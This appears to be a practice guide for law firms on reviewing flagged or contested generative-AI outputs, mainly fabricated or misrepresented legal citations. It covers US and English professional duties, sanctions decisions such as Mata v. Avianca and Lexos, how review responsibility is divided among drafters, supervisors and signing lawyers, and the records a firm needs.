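# Reviewing Flagged and Contested AI Outputs in Legal Practice

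## What a flagged AI output is, and which professional duties apply to it

Lawyers use generative AI to research the law, draft documents and sort large collections of files. Some of its output is wrong. A colleague may be unable to find a cited case, a checking program may mark a quotation as unmatched, or a client, an opponent or the judge may complain. The law firm must then find out whether the output is correct, decide what to do with it in the meantime, and correct any errors in work it has already sent out. Professional rules in the United States and in England and Wales hold lawyers responsible for the result, whichever tool they used.

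*Mata v. Avianca*, which Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan decided in June 2023, made the problem widely known. Lawyers for a man with an injury claim against the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for legal research. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions on such errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts at least six decisions in their brief that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The claimant's lawyers stood by the citations and went back to ChatGPT, then filed text it had written as what they presented as copies of the opinions. A search for the cases in a law report would have settled the question. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to Charlotin's summary, he was punishing their refusal to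 correct the record as well as the original mistake.

### Flags, contests and false authorities

A flag is a recorded doubt about a particular AI output, raised by a person or by software. If the doubt is only mentioned in conversation, nobody is responsible for answering it. An output becomes contested when one person disputes its correctness and another defends it, as the *Mata* lawyers defended their citations. Not every flagged output is contested, since the drafter may check the passage, agree with the doubt and remove the passage.

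A flag may also be mistaken. A citation that nobody can find sometimes contains a typing error or refers to an unreported judgment, and a person may have made the mistake without using AI. Matthew Lee (2026), a barrister who collects British incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly.

A lawyer can rely on AI output without having opened a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report on a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A firm that asks staff only whether they "used AI" on a document could easily miss this kind of use.

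Most of the flags that matter in litigation concern authorities, the cases and statutes that support a legal argument. A fabricated authority is a cited case, statute or quotation that does not exist. A misrepresented authority is a real source that the writer cites for a point it does not support. One brief can contain both. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law.

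Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 errors in US cases. Invented cases made up 53%, false quotations 20% and misdescriptions of real cases 26%, so nearly three quarters were fabrications as defined above. The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher, because a judge or opponent can detect an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that it does not support the argument.

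Some errors fall between the two. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* lists real case names with the wrong citation, "cases" assembled from parts of several real ones, and correct statements of law supported by an invented case. It also describes a lawyer citing, in good faith, a real article or judgment that contains someone else's hallucinated authority. A reviewer who checks only that the cited source exists will miss this last error.

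A flag can concern problems other than a false authority. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions a court had since set aside. Every case cited in such a draft may be real, and it may take a lawyer who knows the client's position to object.

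### Why the software makes these errors

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text, based on the request, what it has written so far, and its training on a very large body of text. A legal citation follows a rigid format of two parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a page, a court and a year, and the model can fill in that format without looking the case up. A famous case appears many times in the training text, so the model usually produces the real citation. On an obscure point, it may blend several real citations or make one up in the right format. It invents quotations the same way, by producing sentences that a judge of that court might have written.

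An AI output can misrepresent a case that really exists. A lawyer who asks for authority that a landlord owes a certain duty has already supplied the proposition. The model may then name a real landlord case and attribute the requested holding to it, because the text that follows such a request normally names a case, then says "the court held that" and states the point in issue.

Many products sold to lawyers try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of real cases, places passages from them in the model's input, and has the model write an answer based on them. The citations then mostly point to real cases. But the search may return a case that uses the same words as the question but decides a different point. The passage may come from a dissent or from the judge's summary of the losing argument, or it may stop just before an important qualification.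 The model also still writes the answer, so it can state the holding more broadly than the passage supports.

A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems of this kind. Those figures are too old to use as error rates for products on sale in late 2026, but they show that retrieval reduces the problem without removing it, and later court decisions support this. In *Farris*, a federal appeal of April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research product sold to lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court as finding that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." A reviewer therefore cannot close a flag just because the output came from a specialist tool or the link opens a real judgment.

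### The duties in the United States

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body that does not license lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. States adopt these rules with variations and enforce them through their own courts and disciplinary bodies. Six of the rules apply directly to a flagged output.

- Rule 1.1 requires competent representation, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. A lawyer who uses an output while ignoring a known doubt about it will struggle to call the work thorough.
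- Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed and to explain enough for them to make decisions. If a flag undermines advice on which the client is about to act, the client needs to hear of it.
- Rule 1.6 protects information relating to the representation and requires reasonable efforts against accidental disclosure. It covers the review as well as the original draft, so a reviewer should not paste a confidential memorandum into a public chatbot to ask whether it is accurate.
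- Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of fact or law to a court knowingly, and requires the lawyer to correct a material false statement that he or she made earlier. A flag changes what the lawyer can claim not to have known.
- Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep the firm's lawyers within the rules, and puts a parallel duty on anyone who directly supervises another lawyer. A supervisor who learns of a breach in time to limit the harm, and does nothing, answers for it personally.
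- Rule 5.3 extends those duties to help from people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is a court rule that a judge can enforce directly, with fines among other penalties. A lawyer who signs, files or later advocates a document certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims have evidentiary support or are likely to have it after investigation. The lawyer certifies only what they believe after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". Castel applied the rule in *Mata*, writing in a line Hicks quotes that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

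Because the Rule 11 certification covers later advocacy, a lawyer who relies on a brief in court after an opponent has questioned it certifies it again, now with notice of the doubt. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion and then wait 21 days before filing it, and during that time the lawyer can withdraw or correct the document. A judge who acts without a motion need not allow those 21 days. The rule normally makes the firm jointly responsible for a lawyer's violation.

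The ABA's ethics committee applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities may choose whether to follow it. It calls on managing lawyers to set clear policies on which uses of generative AI the firm permits. It also calls on supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that lawyers and staff meet their professional duties when they use it. The committee says a lawyer who relies on an output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence. Before filing, the lawyer must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors.

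According to the opinion that Vaquill quotes, the appropriate amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (GAI means generative AI). The committee did not set a number of checks or a sequence of steps, or prescribe a procedure for an output that a colleague has questioned and the drafter wants to keep. Some courts have gone a little further in specifying the result they expect. UNC Law Library notes a change to one state's court rules under which filings must verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". The lawyer still chooses how to verify them.

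### The duties in England and Wales

The leading decision is *Ayinde*, from June 2025, in which the High Court dealt with two cases where lawyers had given it false citations. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. The judges also called on the heads of firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to make sure that lawyers comply, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether those leaders had done so.

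The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, followed with a warning notice on 17 August 2026. *Misuse of AI* (2026) tells solicitors that they should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances the argument. It repeats the *Ayinde* court's view that a lawyer who puts false citations before a court will probably be referred to the regulator, and adds that reliance on an AI output would be no defence. Solicitors remain accountable for work done through the people they supervise, and firms must have effective systems for supervising client matters. The notice creates no new rule, but the SRA will take it into account in disciplinary decisions.

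The notice also covers confidentiality. The SRA cites an immigration tribunal's 2026 remark that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. It warns that the client may permanently lose legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer from the other side. Client information should go into an AI system only where contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it. A firm that uses a second AI system to check the first needs these safeguards for both.

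The Law Gazette reported that the SRA had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and that its investigations concerned supervision and confidentiality as well as inaccurate citations. A report is an allegation, and some came from solicitors who had reported themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how many firms have a problem. Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse* describes *Cork v Smith*, in which a judge publicly admonished the large firm Pinsent Masons after a junior solicitor used AI to draft two misleading letters. A firm that reviews only its briefs and skeleton arguments (the written outlines that advocates give the court) would not check letters like these.

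The Civil Justice Council (CJC), a public body that advises on the civil courts, set up a working group in January 2025. According to the CJC's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the group was to consider whether the courts need rules on lawyers' use of AI in pleadings, witness statements and expert reports. An interim report followed in February 2026, and Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) dates the final report, with 15 recommendations, to 29 October 2026. The recommendations are proposals, and the procedural rules will change only if the rule-making bodies act.

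The CJC decided against requiring any declaration of AI use in documents that lawyers write themselves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) reports that the CJC instead wants the rules to make clear that, at least where AI is involved, a specific legal professional must be identifiable as responsible for the document. The CJC also wants a new Practice Direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules, to consolidate the case law on what courts expect and how they punish misuse.

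The rules for witness statements would be stricter. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substantive content of the statement, with an exception for statements that lawyers prepare and sign for procedural or interim purposes. A statement could therefore be flagged for a reason that checking its accuracy would not resolve. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the example of an employee who uses an AI assistant to turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. The facts may all be the employee's own, but the assistant may have emphasized some events over others or strengthened the language about causation. A reviewer would need to know how the witness and the software had produced the statement. Experts, by contrast, could use AI in the substance of their reports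 if they declared it in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence.

### What the count of court cases can show

Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. Amanda Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and some entries record only a warning.

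Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. When Vaquill analysed it on 12 October 2026, it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In most of the lawyers' entries, the tool at fault is unknown, although roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Lee's British collection, which had 100 entries in October 2026, has a similar make-up. He provisionally classifies 64% as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. A narrower count from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian, cited in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

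The worldwide total may now be growing more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models, and he does not think the overall number is large. He may be right, but the recent quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between the October and November counts. That is more than the fourth-quarter figure, so some of the added cases must concern earlier decisions. Fewer cases could also mean that lawyers check more, or that judges no longer write about a familiar mistake.

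For a firm designing a review procedure, the database is useful mainly for showing what kinds of error reach a judge and what judges do about them. It cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and passed without challenge. It also cannot show which procedures work, because a firm that catches every false citation before filing does not appear in it, just as a firm that has never used AI does not.

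### What the rules leave to the firm

The SRA says its policy is to set the standards that firms must meet, but not to "prescribe exactly how those standards should be met". This has advantages, since a two-person practice and an international firm could hardly use the same procedure, and tools change faster than rules can. It also means that a court or regulator judges a firm's method after something has gone wrong. The SRA's code requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, which is difficult without a note made at the time.

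Suppose an opponent emails a partner the afternoon before a brief is due to say that a case it cites does not appear to exist. Under the rules, the partner is responsible for the answer. But her firm must already have decided who should look for the case, whether the brief may go out before they have finished, and what they should write down.

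## Who carries the review: drafter, supervisor, signing lawyer and firm

A lawyer can delegate the work of checking, such as searching a database, retrieving a judgment or comparing a quotation, but remains responsible for whether the result is correct. For example, the partner who receives the opponent's email can ask an associate to look for the missing case. If the associate reports that it exists and the partner files the brief, the partner still answers to the court for the citation. Delegating the check can help to show that the partner made a reasonable inquiry if she chose a competent person, said what to check and looked at what came back, but it shows very little if she never followed up.

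In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a District of Kansas judge divided the blame for two briefs among five lawyers. Sandeep Seth, who practised with one paralegal and often worked alongside other firms, used ChatGPT to find patent authorities and did not check them. Michael Doell, an associate at the Texas firm working with him, added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections to Seth's draft. Christopher Joe, that firm's managing member and the lead lawyer on the case, did not look at either brief, and nor did his colleague Kenneth Kula, who was abroad on holiday when they were filed. David Cooper, the Kansas lawyer who filed them, read both on the day they were due but checked no citations.

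All five had signed, and Judge Julie Robinson held that each had breached Rule 11. She fined Seth $5,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in her court. She fined Joe and Kula $3,000 each and Cooper $1,000. She admonished Doell publicly but did not fine him. In setting the amounts, Robinson considered remorse as well as each person's role. Cooper had expressed remorse, but Joe and Kula had not.

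### The drafter and the reviewer

A drafter can ask someone else to retrieve cases or tidy citations, but she cannot leave it to later readers to check that the cases say what she claims. Danielle Malaty left that check to others in *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), in the Circuit Court of Cook County. She was a partner at Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers, and drafted parts of a motion challenging a $24 million verdict against the Chicago Housing Authority over lead paint. ChatGPT gave her a nonexistent case, *Mack v. Anderson*. She told Judge Thomas Cushing she had known that other partners would review her work before filing.

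Cushing did not accept this as an excuse for handing over cases she had not read. "That is the lawyer's job, to find and present the law," he wrote. He did not fine her, because the Illinois equivalent of Rule 11 applies only to the person who signs and because she had already lost her job. He said he would contact her separately under the code that requires judges to act on lawyers' misconduct.

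Malaty told nobody that ChatGPT had supplied the authorities, and Seth did not tell his co-counsel either. A firm should require drafters to mark passages that came from AI, so that the next reader knows what to check most closely. That reader can't rely on the marks alone, because a drafter who breaks the firm's rules on AI is unlikely to add them.

The reviewer, who is assigned to decide whether a flagged output is correct, should not be the drafter. Sethi Law Group, an immigration practice in California, employed unlicensed law graduates to write its legal arguments and required them to check their own citations. According to the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), no licensed lawyer read the cases, and the opening brief cited two that did not exist. The judges added that the arrangement may have broken California's rules on supervising non-lawyers and on unlicensed practice, because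 lawyers who had not read the cases could not have made the graduates' work their own.

A librarian or paralegal can establish whether a case exists, but deciding whether it supports the argument takes a lawyer who knows the field well enough to notice a bad answer. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) describes a circular problem in which firms rely on human reviewers to catch convincing errors while AI takes over the research that would teach junior lawyers to recognise them. In a September 2026 order that imposed no sanctions, Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, suggested that firms consider having lawyers write a first draft without AI. A firm can act on the concern with less effort by sending questions of interpretation to lawyers who have argued similar points.

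### The supervising lawyer and Rule 5.1(c)

Under Model Rule 5.1(c), a lawyer is responsible for another lawyer's breach in two situations. The first is when the lawyer orders the conduct, or approves it while knowing specifically what it is. The second is when the lawyer is a partner or manager in the firm, or directly supervises the other lawyer, and learns of the conduct in time to avoid or reduce the harm but does not take reasonable action. A partner who did not know that a colleague invented a citation is therefore not responsible for that breach under 5.1(c).

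A flag can lead to a supervisor knowing of a breach. An unconfirmed doubt is not yet knowledge, but she has that knowledge once someone establishes that the cited case does not exist. Leaving the flag unread is a poor defence, because a court may infer knowledge from the circumstances under the professional conduct rules, and a direct supervisor's duty to make reasonable efforts applies whether or not she knows of any breach.

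In *Jordan*, the plaintiffs reported on 20 May 2025 that they could not find *Mack*. Larry Mason, the lead partner who signed the motion, appeared before Cushing 58 days later and said three times that only one case was at issue. The plaintiffs then identified fourteen places where real cases did not support what the motion said about them, along with errors in two earlier filings, including another invented case. The Circuit Court of Cook County held that Mason and the firm's leaders had failed in their obligations, citing Rule 5.1(c)(2), because nobody had read the rest of Malaty's work and reported the other errors. Cushing ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, which together came to $1,000 for each of the 59.5 hours the plaintiffs' lawyer had spent uncovering the errors. Once Mason knew how Malaty had found *Mack*, his duty as supervisor therefore included having someone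 read her other citations as well as removing the flagged case.

A supervisor may leave that reading to others, but she has to make sure it happens. Lenden Webb, who runs a California firm, had not read a letter to the court that his associate Katherine Cervantes signed in a dispute over evidence, though his name was also in the signature block. The letter cited a case that did not exist and misrepresented another. The Northern District of California sanctioned Cervantes in *Hill v. Workday* (2025). In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang fined Webb $1,001, which he had to pay himself. Kang also ordered four hours of training, half of it on supervision, and made Webb circulate the order to the firm's lawyers and paralegals.

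Webb told the court that he had read the supplier's warning about the accuracy of CoCounsel, which his firm used, but that a sales representative had said there was "no way" it could invent cases. After the error he arranged training, bought citation-checking software and told staff to read every cited case. Kang gave him credit for these steps but remained concerned that Webb had described no new procedure for personally checking the briefs filed under his name.

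Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls the sanction apparently rare because Kang imposed it mainly for a lawyer's failure to supervise another lawyer. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions like the one in this case, so Kang relied on local court rules that incorporate California's professional conduct rules, which cover supervision as well as signing. In Illinois, Cushing declined to sanction two partners, William O'Connell and Daniel Woods, who had worked on the *Jordan* motion without signing it.

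Other courts have also held lawyers responsible for filings they did not sign. EDRM's *Supervisory Duties vis-à-vis “Hallucinated” Citations* (2026) highlights Kang's statement that supervisors who remain counsel of record fail in their duty if they do not question a defective filing, even one they neither drafted nor signed. He took the point from *Mattox*, an Oklahoma federal decision of October 2025. According to the District of Kansas, the fines in *Mattox* were $3,000 for the drafter, $2,000 for a lawyer of record who did not sign and $1,000 for a signer who did not review. A partner who takes her name off the signature line but still runs the case may therefore be answerable for the brief.

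### When a junior may follow the supervisor

Under Model Rule 5.2, lawyers remain bound by the professional rules even when they act on someone else's instructions. However, a junior lawyer does not breach the rules by following a supervisor's "reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty." According to the rule's comments, when a question has two reasonable answers, someone has to choose, and that is normally the supervisor. When it has only one, both lawyers are equally responsible for acting on it.

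Suppose an associate flags a real decision about a landlord's duty to repair. She thinks the court limited its ruling to commercial leases, but the partner thinks the reasoning extends to homes. Both have read the decision and can point to passages that support their readings. Whether the brief may fairly cite it for a residential tenant is then arguable, so the associate may follow the partner's reasonable answer, even if the judge later prefers her reading. She should still record her objection and the partner's reasons, because the exception depends on the partner's answer having been reasonable, which is hard to show if the partner has not read the decision.

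A lawyer may not knowingly cite a decision that does not exist. The partner has no question of interpretation to resolve, so an instruction to leave the citation in does not protect the associate. The same is true of a real case with no bearing on the point. Sethi's firm cited *Singh* on when judges may disbelieve an asylum seeker over small inconsistencies, but *Singh* was about a late request to reopen a case, and the Ninth Circuit found "no colorable argument" that it supported the brief. The reviewer therefore needs to check first whether the source exists and whether it discusses the subject at all. Only a disagreement that remains after those checks should go to the supervisor as a matter of judgment.

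Rule 5.2 also protects a junior less in court than in a disciplinary hearing, because it is a professional rule and Rule 11 has no matching exception. The District of Kansas found that Doell had breached Rule 11 by signing without a reasonable inquiry, even though his seniors had not asked him to review Seth's research and Seth had 30 years' experience. When Judge Robinson chose the penalty, she took account of the "untenable position" Doell's seniors had put him in, but she did not rely on Rule 5.2. Another judge might be less lenient. A firm should not put an associate's name on a brief that it does not want the associate to check.

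The SRA's code for solicitors in England and Wales has no direct equivalent of Rule 5.2. A junior solicitor there still benefits from a record that they raised the doubt, but cannot assume that following a partner's instruction will satisfy the regulator.

### The signing lawyer

The signing lawyer can have other people find and compare sources, but courts have not agreed on how much of the reading she must do herself. The Ninth Circuit took the strictest position, requiring whoever submits a filing to read the authorities it cites and make sure they are real and accurately described. Mike Sethi, the only lawyer named on the briefs, breached that duty when he signed and filed them, and it was no excuse that he had given the citation checks to subordinates or did not know they had used AI.

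The court fined Sethi and his colleague William Rounds, who had argued the appeal, $2,500 each and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury in each filing whether AI was used, and the signer must certify that the authorities exist. The judges attributed the severity of these penalties to the two lawyers' later conduct. Both had called the false cases typing errors, and Rounds had repeatedly told the judges that nobody had used AI. The penalties are therefore little guide to how a court would punish careless signing alone.

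Mason argued in *Jordan* that nobody could expect him to check more than 58 cases. The Circuit Court of Cook County considered the argument but did not decide how many he should have read. It held that a reasonable inquiry included, at a minimum, reading the newly discovered, favourable case on the trial's main evidence dispute. Mason had repeatedly lost that dispute in front of the jury, so a case supporting his position should have interested him.

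In *Lexos*, none of the five lawyers had verified anything, so Robinson did not have to decide whether a documented check by one of them would have protected the rest. A commentary in the National Law Review takes the decision to mean that there "can be no reliance on others before a pleading is filed," but the opinion also allows a less strict reading. Robinson quoted an earlier decision that "blind reliance" on another lawyer can breach Rule 11, which suggests that relying on a check one has examined may be different. She also faulted the group's "collective failure to devise a system" for checking its filings, and a system normally involves dividing the work. A firm that files in the Ninth Circuit should still have its signing lawyer read every authority. Elsewhere, a firm can probably defend dividing the work if the signer has seen the results and has personally read the most important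 cases and any that someone flagged.

The number of signatures is easier to control. Robinson observed that Joe and Kula could have avoided the risk by not signing, and Cushing advised that the lawyer who did the work or actively supervised it should sign the filing. At Goldberg Segalla, colleagues sent finished documents to Mason's assistant, who filed them using a template that already contained Mason's electronic signature. A firm can prevent this by having the signer personally approve each final version after seeing which flags remain open.

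### Local counsel

A lawyer from another state usually needs a court's permission to appear in a particular case, and many courts also require a locally admitted lawyer to take part. This local counsel can leave the research and drafting to the visiting firm, but still certifies the brief by signing it. In Kansas, visiting lawyers cannot file documents directly, and a court rule requires local counsel to sign the visiting lawyers' papers and take a meaningful part in the case.

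Cooper had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft from the same team. When the defective briefs arrived, nothing looked wrong to him, so he relied on Seth and Doell. The District of Kansas held that he had delegated his own duty. Cooper told Robinson that his firm was preparing a policy requiring local counsel to check all citations independently, and he gave up acting as local counsel for 12 months.

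A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. Keckley (2026) reports that the judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Cooper could say much the same and still paid $1,000, so late delivery and an apology do not reliably prevent a fine, and in Delaware they did not prevent the finding of a breach.

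Judge Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, went much further in June 2026. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, she removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited invented authorities, and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in her district for two years.

Local counsel can reduce the risk by agreeing at the outset on deadlines for drafts and by asking for copies of the cited cases with each draft. If a brief arrives too late to check, they can either ask the court for more time or decline to sign.

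### The general counsel, the compliance officer and the firm

Larger firms often have a general counsel, a lawyer who advises the firm itself. SRA-regulated firms must have a compliance officer for legal practice, who takes reasonable steps to ensure the firm follows SRA rules and promptly reports serious breaches. Either can delegate an investigation or the daily running of the procedure, but cannot sign off a citation for the lawyer who certifies the brief.

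A firm's general counsel is useful in a contested review mainly because they are independent. A partner who has defended a citation to a client or a judge has a personal reason to hope that the error is small. Mason, for example, had signed the motion, argued the same point at trial and then told Cushing how far the problem extended. A general counsel should be able to take such a review away from the partner and order a wider search, but the review still depends on that search being thorough. Goldberg Segalla's lawyers described the firm's investigation as "exhaustive" in a court filing, although it had missed or failed to disclose most of the errors.

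The firm also needs someone to find out whether lawyers follow its policies. Joe's firm prohibited AI, and Sethi's did too, according to its lawyers. Goldberg Segalla barred the use of AI without prior approval until 12 March 2025, five days before it filed the *Jordan* motion. From then on, it required meticulous review of any output. Realtid's *AI-hallucineringar skakar juridiken*, a Swedish news report, describes a similar failure at the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell in April 2026. After its opponents found several AI-generated errors in a bankruptcy filing, the firm acknowledged them and said that its lawyers had not followed internal guidelines. Robinson told Joe that a ban without training, enforcement or verification did not reassure her, particularly since the ban would not apply to outside co-counsel.

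*SRA supervision and AI* (2026), a Legal Futures guest post by Eleonora Dimitrova, predicts that in England and Wales the SRA will treat unclear ownership as a sign that a firm had lost control of its systems. It also argues that checking outputs is "not a primary control" and predicts that supervisors will look at earlier decisions, such as why the firm chose a tool. The post undervalues checking, at least for court documents, where American judges have based their findings on whether anyone read the cases.

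Courts differ on whether the firm itself must pay. Illinois appeal courts disagree about whether the state's signature rule extends to law firms, and Cushing did not decide the question because Goldberg Segalla had accepted responsibility. Robinson fined only individuals, and in *Leiske v. Kidd* the court fined a partner but not the firm. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Pennsylvania federal judge, Mark Kearney, ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal services charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group.

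### Do more reviewers make the check weaker?

When reviewers are added after a missed error, each may do less because the others are there. Malaty expected the partners to check her authorities, and Mason trusted the team to have done so. In *Lexos*, Cooper relied on Seth and Doell, while Doell's seniors expected no substantive review from him. The District of Kansas also cites *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case in which false authorities reached a brief even though more than one firm was involved. Wilner, a court-appointed official, ordered the claimant's law firms to pay $31,000 in total. The ABA Journal reports that he wrote in his decision that he had found the false authorities persuasive and had nearly included them in an order.

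In a hypothetical example, a careful reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors and a second, equally careful and working independently, catches 80% of the rest, so four get through. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, 25 get through, more than the 20 that one careful reviewer would miss alone. Nobody has measured how much lawyers relax when someone else is also reviewing, and court decisions can't supply the figure because judges don't see the errors that a second reader caught before filing.

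The usual solution is to give each check one named owner. This removes some of the ambiguity, since a person who knows that nobody else will open the cases has less reason to skip them, but it is not enough. Seth was the named owner in *Lexos*, and his colleagues said that he had overall responsibility for researching, drafting, reviewing, finalising and filing both briefs. Sethi's brief writers were clearly instructed to check their own citations. In both cases the drafter also owned the check, and nobody asked for evidence that it had been done.

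Making one person responsible for a check works better if that person did not write the passage and has to hand over something the next person can inspect, such as a copy of the case with the relevant paragraph marked. Different people can be responsible for different checks. A paralegal might confirm that all 40 authorities in a brief exist, while an associate decides whether they support the argument. If the signing lawyer also reads the cases, she is making her own inquiry and should not skip a case because the associate approved it. The firm then gets a second reading, and both readers know the associate was responsible for the first.

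### Assigning the steps

No court has prescribed a complete division of work. The table sets out one that fits the decisions above. A hold bars anyone from using or sending a flagged output until its review is closed.

| Step | Large firm | Sole practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Record the flag | Whoever notices the problem; the drafter cannot dismiss it alone | The practitioner, or an assistant who notices it |
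| Impose the hold and name a reviewer | Supervising lawyer, who chooses someone other than the drafter | The practitioner, who also decides whether to seek outside help |
| Find the source | Librarian, paralegal or associate, using a legal database | An assistant or the practitioner, using a legal database |
| Decide whether it supports the point | Reviewer with experience of that area of law | The practitioner, rereading the source apart from the draft; an outside lawyer if doubt remains |
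| Settle a disagreement | Supervising lawyer; general counsel if the supervisor wrote or defended the passage | An outside lawyer, or remove the passage |
| Lift the hold | Supervising lawyer, after seeing the reviewer's evidence | The practitioner, after writing down what the source says |
| Approve and sign | Signing lawyer, who reads the authorities and approves the final version | The practitioner, who does the same |
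| Act as local counsel | Local lawyer, who checks the visiting firm's citations before signing | The practitioner, who agrees a delivery deadline in advance |
| Decide whether an error requires disclosure | Signing lawyer with the general counsel or compliance officer | The practitioner, with advice from outside counsel or a bar ethics helpline |
| Make sure the procedure is working | General counsel or compliance officer | The practitioner, on a fixed date |

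A sole practitioner has to review her own drafts unless she pays or asks someone else to do it. She can wait before reviewing, work from a list of citations instead of the finished prose, and write down what each case decides before comparing it with the brief. These steps make it harder to read the draft's claim into the case, but they are weaker than a second lawyer's judgment. For a contested point on which the client's case depends, an hour of another lawyer's time may be worth paying for. The practitioner must first check for conflicts of interest and protect the client's confidential information, though the other lawyer may need only the published case and the sentence that cites it.

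Seth was in nearly this position, and he was also caring for his dying mother and aunt while he wrote the briefs. Judge Robinson of the District of Kansas was sympathetic, but pointed out that he could have told one of his co-counsel that he needed help, or asked the court for more time. His family circumstances would have been good cause for an extension. A practitioner with no co-counsel can still ask for an extension, and should do so before the deadline if a flag is still unresolved on an authority the brief needs.

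## The records and systems a firm needs before the first flag

To review every flag, a firm first needs an inventory of the AI tools its people use, a channel for raising flags, a flag register, a way to place a hold in its document system, and a checkpoint before anyone files or sends a document. A small firm can build all five from software it already has.

Missing records made matters worse for City Law Practice, a firm of solicitors, in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (UKUT 81), an Upper Tribunal immigration decision published in February 2026. The firm had lodged legal arguments containing false citations. No individual had signed the arguments, so the judge who found the errors had to order the firm's compliance officer to identify the author. The compliance officer, Zubair Rasheed, was also the supervising solicitor, and the author turned out to be his brother.

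At the hearing, Rasheed told the judges that a spreadsheet listed everyone who had worked on each case. They paused so he could fetch it, but this case was not on it. He gave several explanations of when the firm deleted entries, one of which put the deletion in March 2025, three months before the firm started the claim. He could not say how many other cases his brother had worked on. He had also deleted an old template that he blamed for some of the errors, and could not say clearly what kind of document it was. The judges referred him to the SRA for the false citations and the failure to supervise, and said their concerns about his evidence gave them further reason to do so.

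### An inventory of tools

Potomac Law, an American firm, advises lawyers starting work on a dispute to find out which AI tools are in use, who uses them, on which devices, and how long each tool keeps records by default. The advice concerns clients' evidence, but a law firm can use the same questions to inventory its own tools. The inventory should include AI functions in ordinary office products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI, and any personal accounts that staff use for work.

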